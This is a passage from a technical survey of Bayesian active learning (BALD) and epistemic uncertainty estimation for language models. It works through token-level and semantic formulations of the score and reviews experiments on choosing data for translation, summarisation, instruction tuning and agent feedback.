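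$$\mathrm I[y;\theta\mid x,\mathcal D]=\mathbb E_{\theta}\,\mathbb E_{y\sim p(y\mid x,\theta)}\big[\log_2 p(y\mid x,\theta)-\log_2 p(y\mid x,\mathcal D)\big],$$

so we can generate a text from one posterior sample, compute its probability under all of them, and compare the first sample's probability with the average. If each of ten samples generates five texts, that takes 50 texts and 500 probabilities per prompt. This is affordable for a few hundred prompts but slow for a large pool.

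### The chain rule

Most methods work token by token instead. Let $y_{<t}$ be the tokens before token $t$, and count the marker that ends a text as a token. The entropy of a text is the sum of the entropies of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

$$\mathrm H[y\mid x,\mathcal D]=\sum_t\mathbb E_{y_{<t}}\big[\mathrm H[y_t\mid y_{<t},x,\mathcal D]\big].$$

The same rule holds for a model with fixed parameters $\theta$. Subtracting its average entropy gives

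$$\mathrm I[y;\theta\mid x,\mathcal D]=\sum_t\mathbb E_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm H[y_t\mid y_{<t},x,\mathcal D]-\mathbb E_{\theta\sim p(\theta\mid y_{<t},x,\mathcal D)}\big[\mathrm H[y_t\mid y_{<t},x,\theta]\big]\Big].$$

Each term is a BALD score for one token, but its posterior also depends on the earlier tokens. If the annotator's answer starts with "June", the models that expected "June" become more plausible. With $T$ posterior samples, sample $s$ therefore gets the weight

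$$w_s=\frac{\prod_{i<t}p_s(y_i\mid y_{<i},x)}{\sum_{r=1}^{T}\prod_{i<t}p_r(y_i\mid y_{<i},x)}.$$

Both the averaged prediction for token $t$ and the average entropy have to use these weights.

Suppose we ask for the month and year of a treaty and have two equally weighted posterior samples. The first gives June a probability of 0.99 and July 0.01. It also gives 1950 a probability of 0.99 and 1951 0.01, regardless of the month. The second reverses both pairs of probabilities. The month has a BALD score of 0.92 bits. Once we know that the month is June, the samples have weights of 0.99 and 0.01, so the year adds only 0.06 bits, for a total of 0.98 bits.

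With equal weights, the year would also score 0.92 bits and the total would be 1.84 bits, more than the 1-bit maximum for two samples. These are the same numbers as for example B and its copy B′, because two tokens can give the same information, just as two images in a batch can.

*Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020) shows that a simple average of token scores does not converge to the mutual information of the whole text as we sample more texts. Malinin and Gales also tried reweighting the models by how well each had predicted the earlier tokens, but mutual information then did worse in their tests than it did with equal weights.

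One possible reason is that the weights quickly concentrate on one posterior sample. If one sampled model predicts tokens better than another by an average of 0.2 bits per token, its weight after 50 tokens is about a thousand times as large, and the rest of the text adds almost nothing to the score. The score is then limited by the number of posterior samples, as BatchBALD's score is in a large batch.

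### Averaging token scores along one text

Sengupta, Seth and Chakraborty (2026), in *Distilling What Matters*, use the simple average. Their subject is distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". They run the same text through a model several times with dropout on, compute an ordinary BALD score at every token, and average over the $L$ tokens:

$$\frac1L\sum_{t=1}^{L}\Big(\mathrm H\big[\bar p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)\big]-\frac1T\sum_{s=1}^{T}\mathrm H\big[p_s(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)\big]\Big).$$

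Here $\bar p$ is the average with equal weights. Every pass predicts the next token of the same text, so each bracket is a true mutual information for that token and cannot be negative. But multiplying the average over tokens by $L$ does not give the mutual information of the text, because repeated information is counted again at every token. The average also follows only one path through the tree, so it includes the first token of each alternative but nothing after it.

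Dividing by length removes the bias towards long answers, but it can hide an important disagreement. Suppose the posterior samples disagree by 1 bit about a name in a 100-token answer and agree on everything else. The average is 0.01 bits per token. A two-token answer with a total disagreement of 0.05 bits averages 0.025 bits per token and ranks higher, although its label would provide a twentieth of the information. If annotators charge by the word, information per token may still be a sensible measure of value for money.

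Sengupta and colleagues use the score to skip a training update when the teacher's score is high compared with its own past scores but the student's is not. Skipping these updates raised the average quality score of all five students they tested when they used their own training loss, but lowered it for all five when they used the standard distillation loss.

They also checked whether the rule finds text where the teacher is unreliable. A language model judge rated the teacher's factual accuracy at 25.2 out of 100 where the rule rejected the teacher's guidance and 28.6 elsewhere. The difference could be due to chance ($p=0.06$), so skipping updates may help training for some reason other than gaps in the teacher's knowledge.

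### Subtracting the entropies of different texts

Flores, Spinoso di-Piano and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Assumptions of Active Learning for Translation Tasks with Few Samples*, use a formula that looks similar but measures something else. They generate one translation $\hat y$ and compute the average entropy of its tokens. They then generate $k$ further translations $\hat y^{(1)},\dots,\hat y^{(k)}$ with dropout, compute the same average for each, and subtract their mean:

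$$\frac{1}{|\hat y|}\sum_t\mathrm H\big[p(\hat y_t\mid\hat y_{<t},x)\big]-\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{1}{|\hat y^{(i)}|}\sum_t\mathrm H\big[p(\hat y^{(i)}_t\mid\hat y^{(i)}_{<t},x)\big].$$

BALD's first term averages the predictions of the posterior samples, and its second term uses the same predictions. The translation formula's first term does not average over models, and its two terms use different texts. The result is therefore not a mutual information and can be negative.

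For example, suppose dropout has no effect, so all the posterior samples agree and the true BALD score is zero. The model starts a two-word translation with either word A or word B, each with probability 0.5. The second word is certain after A, while four words are equally likely after B. The average token entropy is therefore 0.5 bits for translations that start with A and 1.5 bits for those that start with B. If the other translations split evenly between the two, the computed score is −0.5 bits when $\hat y$ starts with A and +0.5 bits when it starts with B.

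A high score may simply mean that the main translation happened to include a passage with many possible wordings. Flores and colleagues found that active learning rarely beat random choice, but this is weak evidence about BALD itself.

### Dropout in models shipped without it

The usual argument for MC dropout is that training with dropout already fits an approximate posterior. But many language models are released with a dropout rate of zero. Switching such a model to training mode drops no units, so every pass gives the same output and every correctly calculated BALD score is zero.

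Sengupta and colleagues avoid this by setting attention dropout to 0.1 while they compute the scores, whatever rate the model came with. They tested two older models, GPT2-XL and OPT-2.7B, on 500 texts with three passes each. Every text had a score above zero, and the probability of the top token moved by 0.07 to 0.08 on average.

This shows that the noise changes the predictions, as almost any noise would. For the passes to act as posterior samples, the altered networks must also be plausible given the training data. If the original network was trained without dropout, the altered networks were never fitted to that data. The score then measures how easily random noise changes an answer. That may be related to epistemic uncertainty, but the theory behind MC dropout doesn't show that it is.

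The check also did not cover the newer teachers in the same study, such as Gemma 2 and Qwen2. Flores and colleagues used Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 but did not report a dropout rate for either, so it is unclear how much, if at all, dropout affected their scores.

Training a LoRA adapter with dropout is easier to justify, because the fine-tuning data then shape the networks that dropout produces. Training-free Bayesianization also adds noise after training, but it limits the noise according to how much it worsens the model's fit.

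### "Paris" and "It is Paris"

Suppose we ask a model for the capital of France. One posterior sample always answers "Paris" and the other always answers "It is Paris". If we treat the two strings as different labels, the averaged prediction is 50/50 and the predictive entropy is 1 bit. Each sample gives its answer with probability 1, so the aleatoric term is 0 and the BALD score is 1 bit, the maximum for two samples. If we treat the two answers as one label because they mean the same thing, both samples give that label probability 1 and the score is 0.

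The score of 1 bit is correct, because an annotator's answer would show which style is right and so give information about the parameters. That information is useful if the model has to learn a house style, but not if only the facts matter.

Varied wording makes the string score misleading only when different samples assign different probabilities to the wordings. If both samples gave each answer half the time, the predictive entropy and the aleatoric term would both be 1 bit, and BALD would be 0 over strings as well. Grouping texts by meaning can discard information but not add it, so the BALD score over meanings is never higher than the score over strings.

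### Semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed semantic entropy in 2023 as a way to measure uncertainty over meanings. It works as follows:

1. Generate several answers from the model.
2. Put answers with the same meaning in one group. A common test is whether another model judges that each answer implies the other.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, or just count the answers.
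4. Compute the entropy of the groups.

If six of ten answers say Paris in some form and four say Lyon, the semantic entropy is 0.97 bits.

Grouping answers by meaning handles differences in wording, but one model's semantic entropy cannot separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose we ask a model to name any French city, and then ask for the birthplace of an obscure French poet. It might spread its answers over the same ten cities in the same proportions both times, which would give the same semantic entropy. Yet the uncertainty is aleatoric for the first question, which has many right answers, and epistemic for the second, which has one right answer that the model hasn't learned.

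*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) lists semantic entropy among the measures of total uncertainty. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (Wei, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the spread within a single model, which leaves out disagreement between models. The first description applies if the model's prediction already averages over everything it is unsure of, as it did for Young's well-trained networks, which all predicted 50/50. The second applies if the model is one posterior sample among many, in which case the entropy estimates only the aleatoric term. In either case, estimating the epistemic term requires several models.

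### Disagreement over meanings

With several posterior samples, we can apply the BALD formula to groups of answers. If $p_s(m)$ is the share of sample $s$'s answers that have meaning $m$, the score is

$$\mathrm H\Big[\frac1T\sum_{s}p_s(m)\Big]-\frac1T\sum_{s}\mathrm H\big[p_s(m)\big].$$

Wei and colleagues use this split for computer programs, with different language models in place of posterior samples. They run the programs on test inputs and group those that give the same outputs. In one of their examples, Qwen3-8B wrote three programs with the same mistake, so its semantic entropy was zero. GLM4-9B's programs all made a different mistake. The first term, the entropy of both models' programs combined, is 1 bit. The second, the average entropy within each model, is 0, so the disagreement is 1 bit.

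Such consistent mistakes were common. Wei and colleagues took easy problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest tasks, and had each model write six programs for each problem. They then looked at the problems where at least three programs were wrong. At least five of the six programs shared one wrong behaviour on 49% of these problems for Qwen3-8B and 31% for GLM4-9B. When three of the six programs came from each model, the share fell to 6%.

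They then measured how well uncertainty predicted the share of hidden tests that the programs passed. A correlation of −1 would be perfect:

| Model | Partner | Token entropy, alone | Semantic entropy, alone | Semantic entropy, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GLM4-9B | 0.06 | −0.67 | −0.74 |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | 0.27 | −0.69 | −0.70 |
| gpt-oss-20B | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.20 | −0.60 | −0.71 |

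Grouping by behaviour made by far the largest difference, since token-level entropy was useless or worse. Wei and colleagues also tried the usual grouping method, which checks whether one answer implies the other, but for code it was much less accurate than running the programs.

The benefit of a second model is less certain. GLM4-9B's own semantic entropy had a correlation of −0.74, so adding its programs may have helped Qwen3-8B mainly because GLM4-9B's uncertainty was already a better guide. For gpt-oss-20B, the pair did better than either model alone. But all these tests used the pair's total entropy and did not separately test the disagreement term, which is the part BALD would use. Models from different companies also differ in training data and skill, so they can disagree because one is weaker, even when the model we want to train already answers correctly.

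The number of answers generated per model also affects the score. Suppose two posterior samples each generate Paris half the time and Lyon half the time. Their distributions are identical, so the true BALD score is zero. If each generates only one answer, the formula gives 1 bit when the answers differ and zero when they match. Each happens half the time, so the average score is 0.5 bits. Generating too few answers from each posterior sample can therefore make BALD scores too high, whereas using too few posterior samples usually makes them too low.

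### Draft models

Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*, use small models to estimate the uncertainty of a large one. Some systems already run small "draft" models that propose the next few tokens, which the large "target" model then checks, because this makes generation faster. If $q_1,\dots,q_K$ are the drafts' predictions for the next token, $\bar q$ is their average and $p$ is the target's prediction, the estimate is

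$$\frac1K\sum_{k}\mathrm{KL}(q_k\,\|\,p)=\frac1K\sum_{k}\mathrm{KL}(q_k\,\|\,\bar q)+\mathrm{KL}(\bar q\,\|\,p).$$

The first term on the right is the BALD score we would get by treating the drafts as posterior samples. The second is the distance between the drafts' average and the target.

The second term can be large simply because the drafts are small. Suppose the target gives Paris a probability of 0.99 and Lyon 0.01, while every draft gives each of them 0.5. The drafts' predictions are identical, so the first term is zero, but the second is 2.3 bits. The target's own BALD score cannot exceed its predictive entropy, which is 0.08 bits. Using this estimate to choose which questions to label could therefore select ones the target can already answer.

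Park and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the target and 3-billion-parameter drafts. Nobody knows the true posterior, so they made three copies of the target by adding random noise to its weights, and treated the copies' disagreement as the true epistemic uncertainty. The results therefore show how well the drafts predict the effect of that noise.

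Training each draft on a different part of the target's output cut the typical error of the estimate from 0.33 to 0.20. The estimate's rank correlation with the reference rose from 0.88 to 0.92, but drafts trained on all the data from different starting weights did equally well on this measure. BALD only needs to rank examples, so splitting the data may not matter for choosing which ones to label.

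Training the drafts did not improve the detection of wrong answers either. A wrong answer received a higher uncertainty score than a right one 78.4% of the time with trained drafts and 78.5% with untrained ones. The figure was 78.2% for a method that perturbs the target itself and 77.8% for six drafts with one billion parameters each. The six drafts needed 42% less computation than perturbing the target three times. The tests did not include choosing data to label.

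### Asking the same model again

Yadkori and colleagues (2024), in *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM*, use a method called iterative prompting, which needs only one model. They ask the model a question, put its answer into the prompt as one possible answer, and ask again. If the model has learned how likely each answer is, adding one of them to the prompt shouldn't change its next answer much. The method measures the mutual information between successive answers.

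The two coins in the drawer show why this can work. Two tosses of the same coin are independent once we know which coin it is, so one toss gives information about the next only by giving information about the coin. The first toss gives 0.07 bits about the second and 0.31 bits about the coin. In general, the information shared by two answers is at most the information that one answer gives about the parameters, which is the BALD score. The shared information is therefore a sometimes loose lower bound on that score.

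The bound depends on the model updating its beliefs correctly when it reads an answer. A language model might repeat an answer just because it is in the prompt, which would make the score too high. If a model is confidently wrong and never changes its answer, the score is zero. In tests of when a model should decline to answer, the method did about as well as semantic entropy when most questions had one right answer, and better when many questions had several right answers.

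*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) rewords the question instead. It treats disagreement between the answers to different wordings as epistemic uncertainty, and the spread of answers to a single wording as aleatoric. Rewording that preserves the meaning should not change the answers, so a large epistemic share is a useful warning. But this share measures how sensitive the model is to phrasing, and a model can easily give the same wrong answer to every wording.

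### Uncertainty that a clarification could remove

Someone who asks for the capital of Georgia may mean the country or the American state. Suppose every posterior sample assigns probability 1/2 to Tbilisi and 1/2 to Atlanta. The BALD score is zero because the samples agree on these probabilities, but asking the person which Georgia they mean would still remove the entire one bit of uncertainty.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues argue that this should count as epistemic. They define epistemic uncertainty as whatever an experiment could reduce, in the tradition of Lindley's work on experimental design. The experiment can be a clarifying question, a retrieved document, a better prompt or a few worked examples. If $c$ is the extra text it adds to the prompt, the reducible part is

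$$\mathrm H[y\mid x]-\mathbb E_c\big[\mathrm H[y\mid x,c]\big].$$

Other researchers use the names the other way round. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) generates several clarifications of a question and groups all the answers by meaning. It calls the average entropy within a clarification epistemic and the rest aleatoric, so the bit of uncertainty about Georgia is aleatoric. This makes sense if we treat ambiguity as a property of the question that more training would not remove. Because usage differs, "epistemic" scores from different papers can measure opposite things, and anyone comparing them has to check the formulas.

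In a labelling project, the broader definition is most useful for deciding which labels to pay for. If an annotator asked for the capital of Georgia answers "Tbilisi", we learn which Georgia that person had in mind, but the model learns almost nothing about geography, so it is better to ask the user which one they mean. If the model doesn't know where a poet was born, clarification won't help, but a retrieved document might answer the question without a new label. A label is worth more if the model has to work without retrieval, or if many questions depend on the same missing knowledge.

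The drawback is that we have to guess the source of the uncertainty in advance and have examples of information that might remove it. A language model can often generate plausible clarifications, but retrieving real documents for every question in a pool could take a lot of work.

The difference between the two entropies can be negative, as with the translation formula, because a language model's answers to the clarified questions may not average out to its answers to the original one. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction* avoids this by pooling the same number of answers to each clarified question and computing the total entropy from the pool.

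## Results when the model writes text

Experiments on text generation have mostly used simpler scores than a full BALD calculation, such as the average entropy of the generated tokens. As with images, researchers usually simulate annotation by using translations or summaries that people have already written.

In *Active Learning for Natural Language Generation*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2023) compared four selection rules with random choice on nine datasets. The tasks were paraphrasing, summarising, writing questions about a passage and making informal sentences formal. They fine-tuned FLAN-T5 Large, a model already trained to follow instructions, on up to 1,000 labelled examples. They added the first 200 examples in batches of 20 and the rest in batches of 100, and ran each rule five times.

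Two of the rules measured uncertainty. One used the average token entropy, and the other generated several outputs with dropout on and measured how much their wording differed. Neither is BALD, and both can score a sentence highly just because it has many good paraphrases. The other two rules, core-set selection and in-domain diversity sampling, were meant to pick varied examples.

None of the four methods for choosing data consistently beat random choice. None gave a clear benefit for paraphrasing or formality, and the results for summaries and questions were mixed. Most of the improvement from training came in the first few rounds, sometimes from the first 20 examples alone.

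Perlitz and colleagues then checked two assumptions behind uncertainty sampling. The first is that uncertain examples are the ones the model gets wrong. This was roughly true, because the examples chosen by the dropout rule had worse outputs than average, as did those chosen by token entropy, though less consistently. The second is that examples the model gets wrong are the most useful to label. They tested this with an "oracle" that used the reference texts to pick the examples with the worst outputs. The oracle generally did very poorly, so finding the model's errors more accurately would not have helped.

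Redundancy is also an unlikely cause, because the batches chosen by uncertainty in the first round were about as varied as random ones. They did not contain many more outliers either.

### Rules based on diversity

Tsvigun, Lysenko and colleagues (2022) introduced in-domain diversity sampling in *Active Learning for Abstractive Text Summarization*. They also tested several uncertainty scores on emails with their subject lines, how-to articles with their headlines, and scientific articles with their abstracts. Each round added ten documents, and they ran each rule nine times. No uncertainty score beat random choice, and the one based on the probability of the generated summary did worst.

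The emails selected with this score may explain why. One was a horoscope that someone had forwarded with the subject line "These things are beginning to scare me". That subject line can't be worked out from the horoscope, so training on the pair teaches the model little about summarising. Almost 9% of the examples selected with this score were also redundant because they overlapped with others in the same batch.

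The alternative ignores the model's uncertainty. If $\bar s(x,U)$ is a document's average similarity to the unlabelled documents and $\bar s(x,L)$ its average similarity to the labelled ones, the score is

$$\lambda\,\bar s(x,U)-(1-\lambda)\,\bar s(x,L),\qquad \lambda=0.67.$$

For example, a typical document with a similarity of 0.8 to the pool and 0.5 to the labelled set would score 0.37. An equally typical document with a similarity of 0.9 to the labelled set would score 0.24. An unusual document with a similarity of 0.2 to the pool and 0.1 to the labelled set would score only 0.10, although core-set selection would favour it because nothing like it has a label yet.

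This rule beat random choice on all three datasets, especially with few labels. It also saves time because it doesn't generate summaries for the pool. With the uncertainty scores, choosing documents took much longer than training the model.

The rule did worse in the tests by Perlitz and colleagues. One possible reason is that they took the document features directly from FLAN-T5. Tsvigun and colleagues first trained their feature model on the unlabelled documents, and their results were substantially worse without this step.

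The most favourable results for active learning come from Tsvigun, Vasilev and colleagues (2025), in *ATGen*, a software framework for labelling projects. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on trivia questions, grade-school maths, reading comprehension and email subject lines. Three rules consistently beat random choice:

- HUDS adds an uncertainty score to a measure of how far a text lies from the centre of a group of similarly uncertain texts.
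- HADAS looks for texts on which the model is likely to make things up.
- Facility location chooses a set of texts such that every text in the pool has a similar one in the set.

On the trivia questions, labelling 4% of the dataset using these rules worked as well as labelling over 12% at random. The reduction in labels was similar when DeepSeek-R1, a large language model, wrote the answers instead of people. *ATGen* estimates that active learning can cut the cost of such automatic labelling by a factor of two to four, not counting the computation needed to retrain the small model. On the maths problems, DeepSeek-R1's mistakes lowered accuracy by several percentage points, whichever rule was used to choose the problems.

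BALD was not among the successful rules. Facility location does not use uncertainty, so a project can get much of this benefit by choosing examples that cover the pool well. HUDS may gain something from its uncertainty term, but its success alone doesn't show that, because HUDS also selects for diversity.

### Translation with 100 or 500 labels

Translation looked more promising than summarisation. Several earlier studies had found that uncertainty sampling beat random choice, and the source text constrains the length and content of a translation more than those of a summary. Labels can also cost up to $5 a sentence for specialised work.

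Flores and colleagues tested Flan-T5 Base, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 2 billion on translation from English into Afrikaans, German and Filipino. The pool had 10,000 sentences, and the budgets were 100 and 500 sentences. They compared random choice with six rules, including the BALD variant that subtracts the entropies of different translations. They measured quality with ChrF+, which scores the overlap in short character sequences with a reference translation from 0 to 100.

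With 100 labels, a selection rule significantly beat random choice in 7 of 54 comparisons, and three of the seven wins were BALD's. The table gives the average scores for BALD and random choice, with an asterisk for each of those wins:

| Model and language | Random, 100 | BALD, 100 | Random, 500 | BALD, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, Afrikaans | 7.3 | 7.2 | 28.4 | 29.6 |
| Flan-T5, German | 42.5 | 42.7 | 43.7 | 43.9 |
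| Flan-T5, Filipino | 31.2 | 19.8 | 31.3 | 29.7 |
| Llama 3.1, Afrikaans | 67.7 | 68.3* | 68.4 | 68.9 |
| Llama 3.1, German | 74.6 | 74.2 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Llama 3.1, Filipino | 63.7 | 64.5* | 64.6 | 63.4 |
| Gemma 2, Afrikaans | 58.1 | 60.0* | 59.1 | 59.6 |
| Gemma 2, German | 68.2 | 68.6 | 68.3 | 68.4 |
| Gemma 2, Filipino | 58.3 | 59.1 | 58.4 | 60.3 |

The wins are weak evidence because each rule had only three runs. With so few, the test reaches significance only if every run of the selection rule beats every random run. That happens by chance once in 20 comparisons, so about three of the 54 comparisons would be significant even if no rule worked. Three wins out of nine is more than BALD would usually get by luck, but BALD stands out only because we are looking at the best of six rules. One of its three wins, Llama on Filipino, became a loss with 500 labels.

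BALD averaged higher than random choice in six of the nine settings with 100 labels and in seven with 500. It may therefore have a small advantage, but three runs are too few to establish it. The largest difference in the table favored random choice, which scored 11 points higher than BALD for Flan-T5 on Filipino with 100 labels.

### Do the scores predict useful training data?

Flores and colleagues also checked whether the scores were related to the results, without running the labelling loop. They drew 100 random sets of 100 sentence pairs, trained a model on each set and calculated the rank correlation between a set's average BALD score and the trained model's test score. The correlation was between −0.09 and 0.09 in all nine settings. Together, all eleven measures of uncertainty and diversity explained about 5% to 15% of the variance in test scores, and about 3% to 20% when each set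 had 500 pairs.

Eleven unrelated measures fitted to 100 results would explain 11% of the variance on average by chance. The actual measures explained an average of about 9% for the smaller sets and 11% for the larger ones, so there is no sign that they predicted anything.

But random sets are a limited test of a selection rule, because their average scores differ little. The average score of 100 random sentences has a tenth of the standard deviation of single-sentence scores. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the top 100 of 10,000 sentences average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, which is 27 times the standard deviation between random sets. A batch chosen by BALD therefore lies far outside the range of scores used to compute the correlations. The 54 direct comparisons do use such batches, but with only three runs each.

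Random variation in training also hides much of any effect from the choice of sentences. Flores and colleagues took ten random sets of sentences, trained on each in ten different orders, and compared the variation in test scores within sets with the variation between them. Order accounted for 53% to 90% of the variance with 100 sentences, and 65% to 94% with 500. If the choice of sentences had no effect, this calculation would still attribute only about 91% to order, because an average over ten runs contains some noise. The figure for Llama on Filipino was 90%, so the random sets did not differ detectably.

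The different orders came from different random seeds, which may also have changed other parts of training, such as dropout. Either way, the noise limits the correlations. If order explains 80% of the variance, even a perfect measure of a set's quality would correlate at only about 0.45 with the result of a single training run.

The last experiment had a clearer result. Flores and colleagues sorted the pool by how well each model translated the sentences before fine-tuning, divided it into ten equal groups and trained on 500 sentences from one group at a time. The models improved most when they trained on sentences they already translated well or fairly well. The pattern was stronger with 2,000 sentences. Most selection rules instead chose mainly sentences with low or middling translation scores.

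### Comparing the explanations

Poor uncertainty estimates are one possible reason for these results. The BALD variant used for translation is not a mutual information, and fine-tuning makes other scores unreliable too. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measured how well twelve confidence scores rank a model's outputs by quality, before and after fine-tuning. Its tests included English-to-Afrikaans translation and the three models Flores and colleagues used. The ranking got worse in 112 of the 216 combinations of score, model and task, and better in 104. Ranking quality could fall by as much as 0.29 between one pass through the training data and the next, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is random. Active learning fine-tunes the model again in every round, so a score that works in one round may not work in the next.

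However, better estimates of error would not be enough. The oracle used perfect information about which outputs scored worst, and it still failed. Similarly, in the sorted translation data, the hardest sentences were not the most useful, even when their difficulty was known exactly. Paplhám and colleagues found something similar when they used the true regret to choose which images to label.

These tests don't show whether a better *epistemic* score would work. An output can get a low score because the model lacks knowledge, because it used different words from the reference, or because the reference is bad. BALD should select only the first kind. None of these studies used a correctly calculated mutual information with good posterior samples, so their results are better evidence about uncertainty sampling in general than about BALD.

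Noisy reference texts clearly contributed to the failure in the email experiments, where the horoscope's subject line was useless as a summary. Noise would also explain why the oracle did badly, because it selects examples whose references the model cannot match. But noise cannot fully explain the translation results. Flores and colleagues inspected the difficult Filipino sentences and found that they were not noisy, though they did not check the German or Afrikaans ones. Repeating the experiments without the bad references would show how much of the failure is due to noise.

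Knowledge from pretraining probably explains why so many differences are small. With Llama and Gemma, increasing the number of randomly chosen labeled examples from 100 to 500 changed the score by −0.4 to 1.0 points. If 400 extra labels add at most one point, even a perfect selection rule has little room to improve on random choice in this range. Fine-tuning may mostly teach these models what kind of output we want, which a few examples of any sort can do.

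The Filipino translations support this. With one training order, the model correctly produced at least one word that was not in its training data in 42.7% of the test sentences, compared with 16.3% for another order of the same data. The model must have learned those words in pretraining, and the order affected how well it used them. It used new words from the training data less reliably. After one run reached the word *panalangin* (prayer) late in its first pass, the model wrongly put it in 253 of 1,012 test sentences. It did not make this error with a different order in which the word came earlier.

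Flan-T5 on Afrikaans is an exception because pretraining had barely prepared the model for the task. Its score rose from 7 to 28 points as the number of randomly chosen labelled examples grew from 100 to 500, so there was plenty of room to improve. With 500 labels, BALD beat random choice by only 1.2 points, which is within the variation between runs, and the other five rules did worse than random choice. Pretraining therefore cannot be the only reason that selection fails.

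Small budgets alone do not explain the failures, because in-domain diversity sampling and the rules in *ATGen* beat random choice while adding as few as ten texts per round. Small budgets also make gains harder to measure, since the order of the examples can matter more than the choice of examples. A real one-point advantage could go undetected with only three runs. The translation experiments stopped at 500 labels, so they do not show whether BALD would help with several thousand.

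The evidence is strongest against the idea that a model learns best from the examples it gets most wrong. Most of the experiments combined pretraining, noisy training runs and the lack of an epistemic score, so the separate effect of each is unclear.

### Choosing among existing answers

Better results are available for instruction tuning, which trains a model on pairs of instructions and good responses, but the responses usually exist before the pairs are selected. In *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2026) chose 5% to 15% of the 52,000 pairs in each of two datasets. They wanted to save training time and remove bad examples, so their method can use the existing response to score each pair.

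They train five LoRA adapters on the whole dataset, using GPT-2, a small older model, as a stand-in for the larger one. For each pair, they record the length of the gradient, which shows how strongly the pair pushes the adapter's weights to change. If $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the average lengths after the first and second passes through the data, and $V_2$ is the variance between the adapters after the second, the score is

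$$\frac{G_1-G_2}{G_1}\cdot\frac{1}{V_2}.$$

Suppose the average length falls from 10 to 4 for each of two pairs, a relative drop of 0.6. If the variance is 0.5 for the first pair and 2 for the second, their scores are 1.2 and 0.3. The method ranks the first pair higher because the adapters agree more on it.

BALD selects examples with high disagreement, measured before the label arrives, when the label might resolve it. The gradient method measures the disagreement that remains after every adapter has trained on the response, which may mean the response is ambiguous or wrong. Yuan and colleagues call this variance epistemic uncertainty, but they use it to reject examples.

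With Llama 2 models, the selected subsets matched or beat both random choice and a strong existing filter in 19 of 24 cases, as judged by two large language models. In many cases, the models trained on these subsets also did at least as well as models trained on all the data. Human judges were less decisive, preferring the model trained on 10% of the first dataset in 44 of 100 comparisons and the model trained on all of it in 37, with 19 ties. On the second dataset, the counts were 49 and 43.

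This is good evidence that a small, well-chosen subset can replace a large instruction dataset, but it doesn't show that the method saves labels, because someone has to write all 52,000 responses before the method can choose 5% of them.

### Choosing where an expert gives feedback

In *SynAct*, Liu, Li and Klinkner (2026) studied a case where the feedback does not already exist. Their agents are language models that carry out tasks in several steps, such as querying a database, running shell commands or helping a customer. Because an expert's time is limited, the method tries to find the individual decisions that most need an explanation.

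It runs the agent eight times on each task and finds points where different runs took different actions from the same situation. The score is the mutual information between the action $A$ and the final outcome $O$:

$$\mathrm I[A;O]=\mathrm H[O]-\mathrm H[O\mid A].$$

If four of the eight runs take one action and all reach the same result, while the other four take another action and all reach a different result, the score is 1 bit. If all eight runs end the same way, the score is 0, however much their actions differed. Computing the score doesn't require knowing which outcome is correct. Claude Opus 4.6, acting as the expert, then receives the chosen decisions and writes a short set of rules for the agent to use on later tasks.

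The formula resembles BALD's, but the score measures variation from the model's random choice of tokens, not epistemic uncertainty in BALD's sense. All eight runs come from one model with fixed parameters, so there is only one posterior sample and the BALD score would be 0. The score shows which token choices were associated with different outcomes, and more training data would not necessarily reduce it.

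Accuracy on new tasks rose in all 16 combinations of four agents and four benchmarks, by an average of 8.3 percentage points after one round of feedback. Part of the gain comes from how the agents use the rules. An agent first tries the task without them and stops if it succeeds. If it fails, it may try again with the rules, so they can never turn a correct answer into a wrong one. When Liu and colleagues applied two rival methods in the same way, only after a failed first try, those methods achieved over half the gain in the 12 combinations tested.

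Getting feedback from the expert seems to have mattered much more than which decisions the expert saw. In an early comparison over eight combinations, choosing decisions by mutual information raised accuracy by 12.5 points, compared with 8.2 for random selection and 6.8 for the entropy of the actions. Under the final test procedure, which covered all 16 combinations, every selection rule, including random selection, raised accuracy by between 6.6 and 7.6 points. Liu and colleagues explain that when one kind of mistake dominates a benchmark, almost any sample of decisions will reveal it to the expert.
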